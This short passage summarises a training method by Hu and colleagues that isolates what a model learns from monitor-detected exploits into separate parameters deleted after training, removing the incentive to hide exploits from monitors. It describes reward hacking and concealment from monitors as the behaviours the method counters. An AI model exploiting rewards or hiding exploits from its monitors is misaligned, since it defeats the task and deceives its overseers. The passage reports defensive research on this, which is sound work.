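When a monitor detects an exploit, Hu and colleagues' training program confines what the model learns from it to a separate set of parameters, which the developers delete after training. The model isn't penalized for the exploit, so it gains no reward by hiding it. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this method prevented exploits, including some that the monitors couldn't detect, and the models still learned the intended task.
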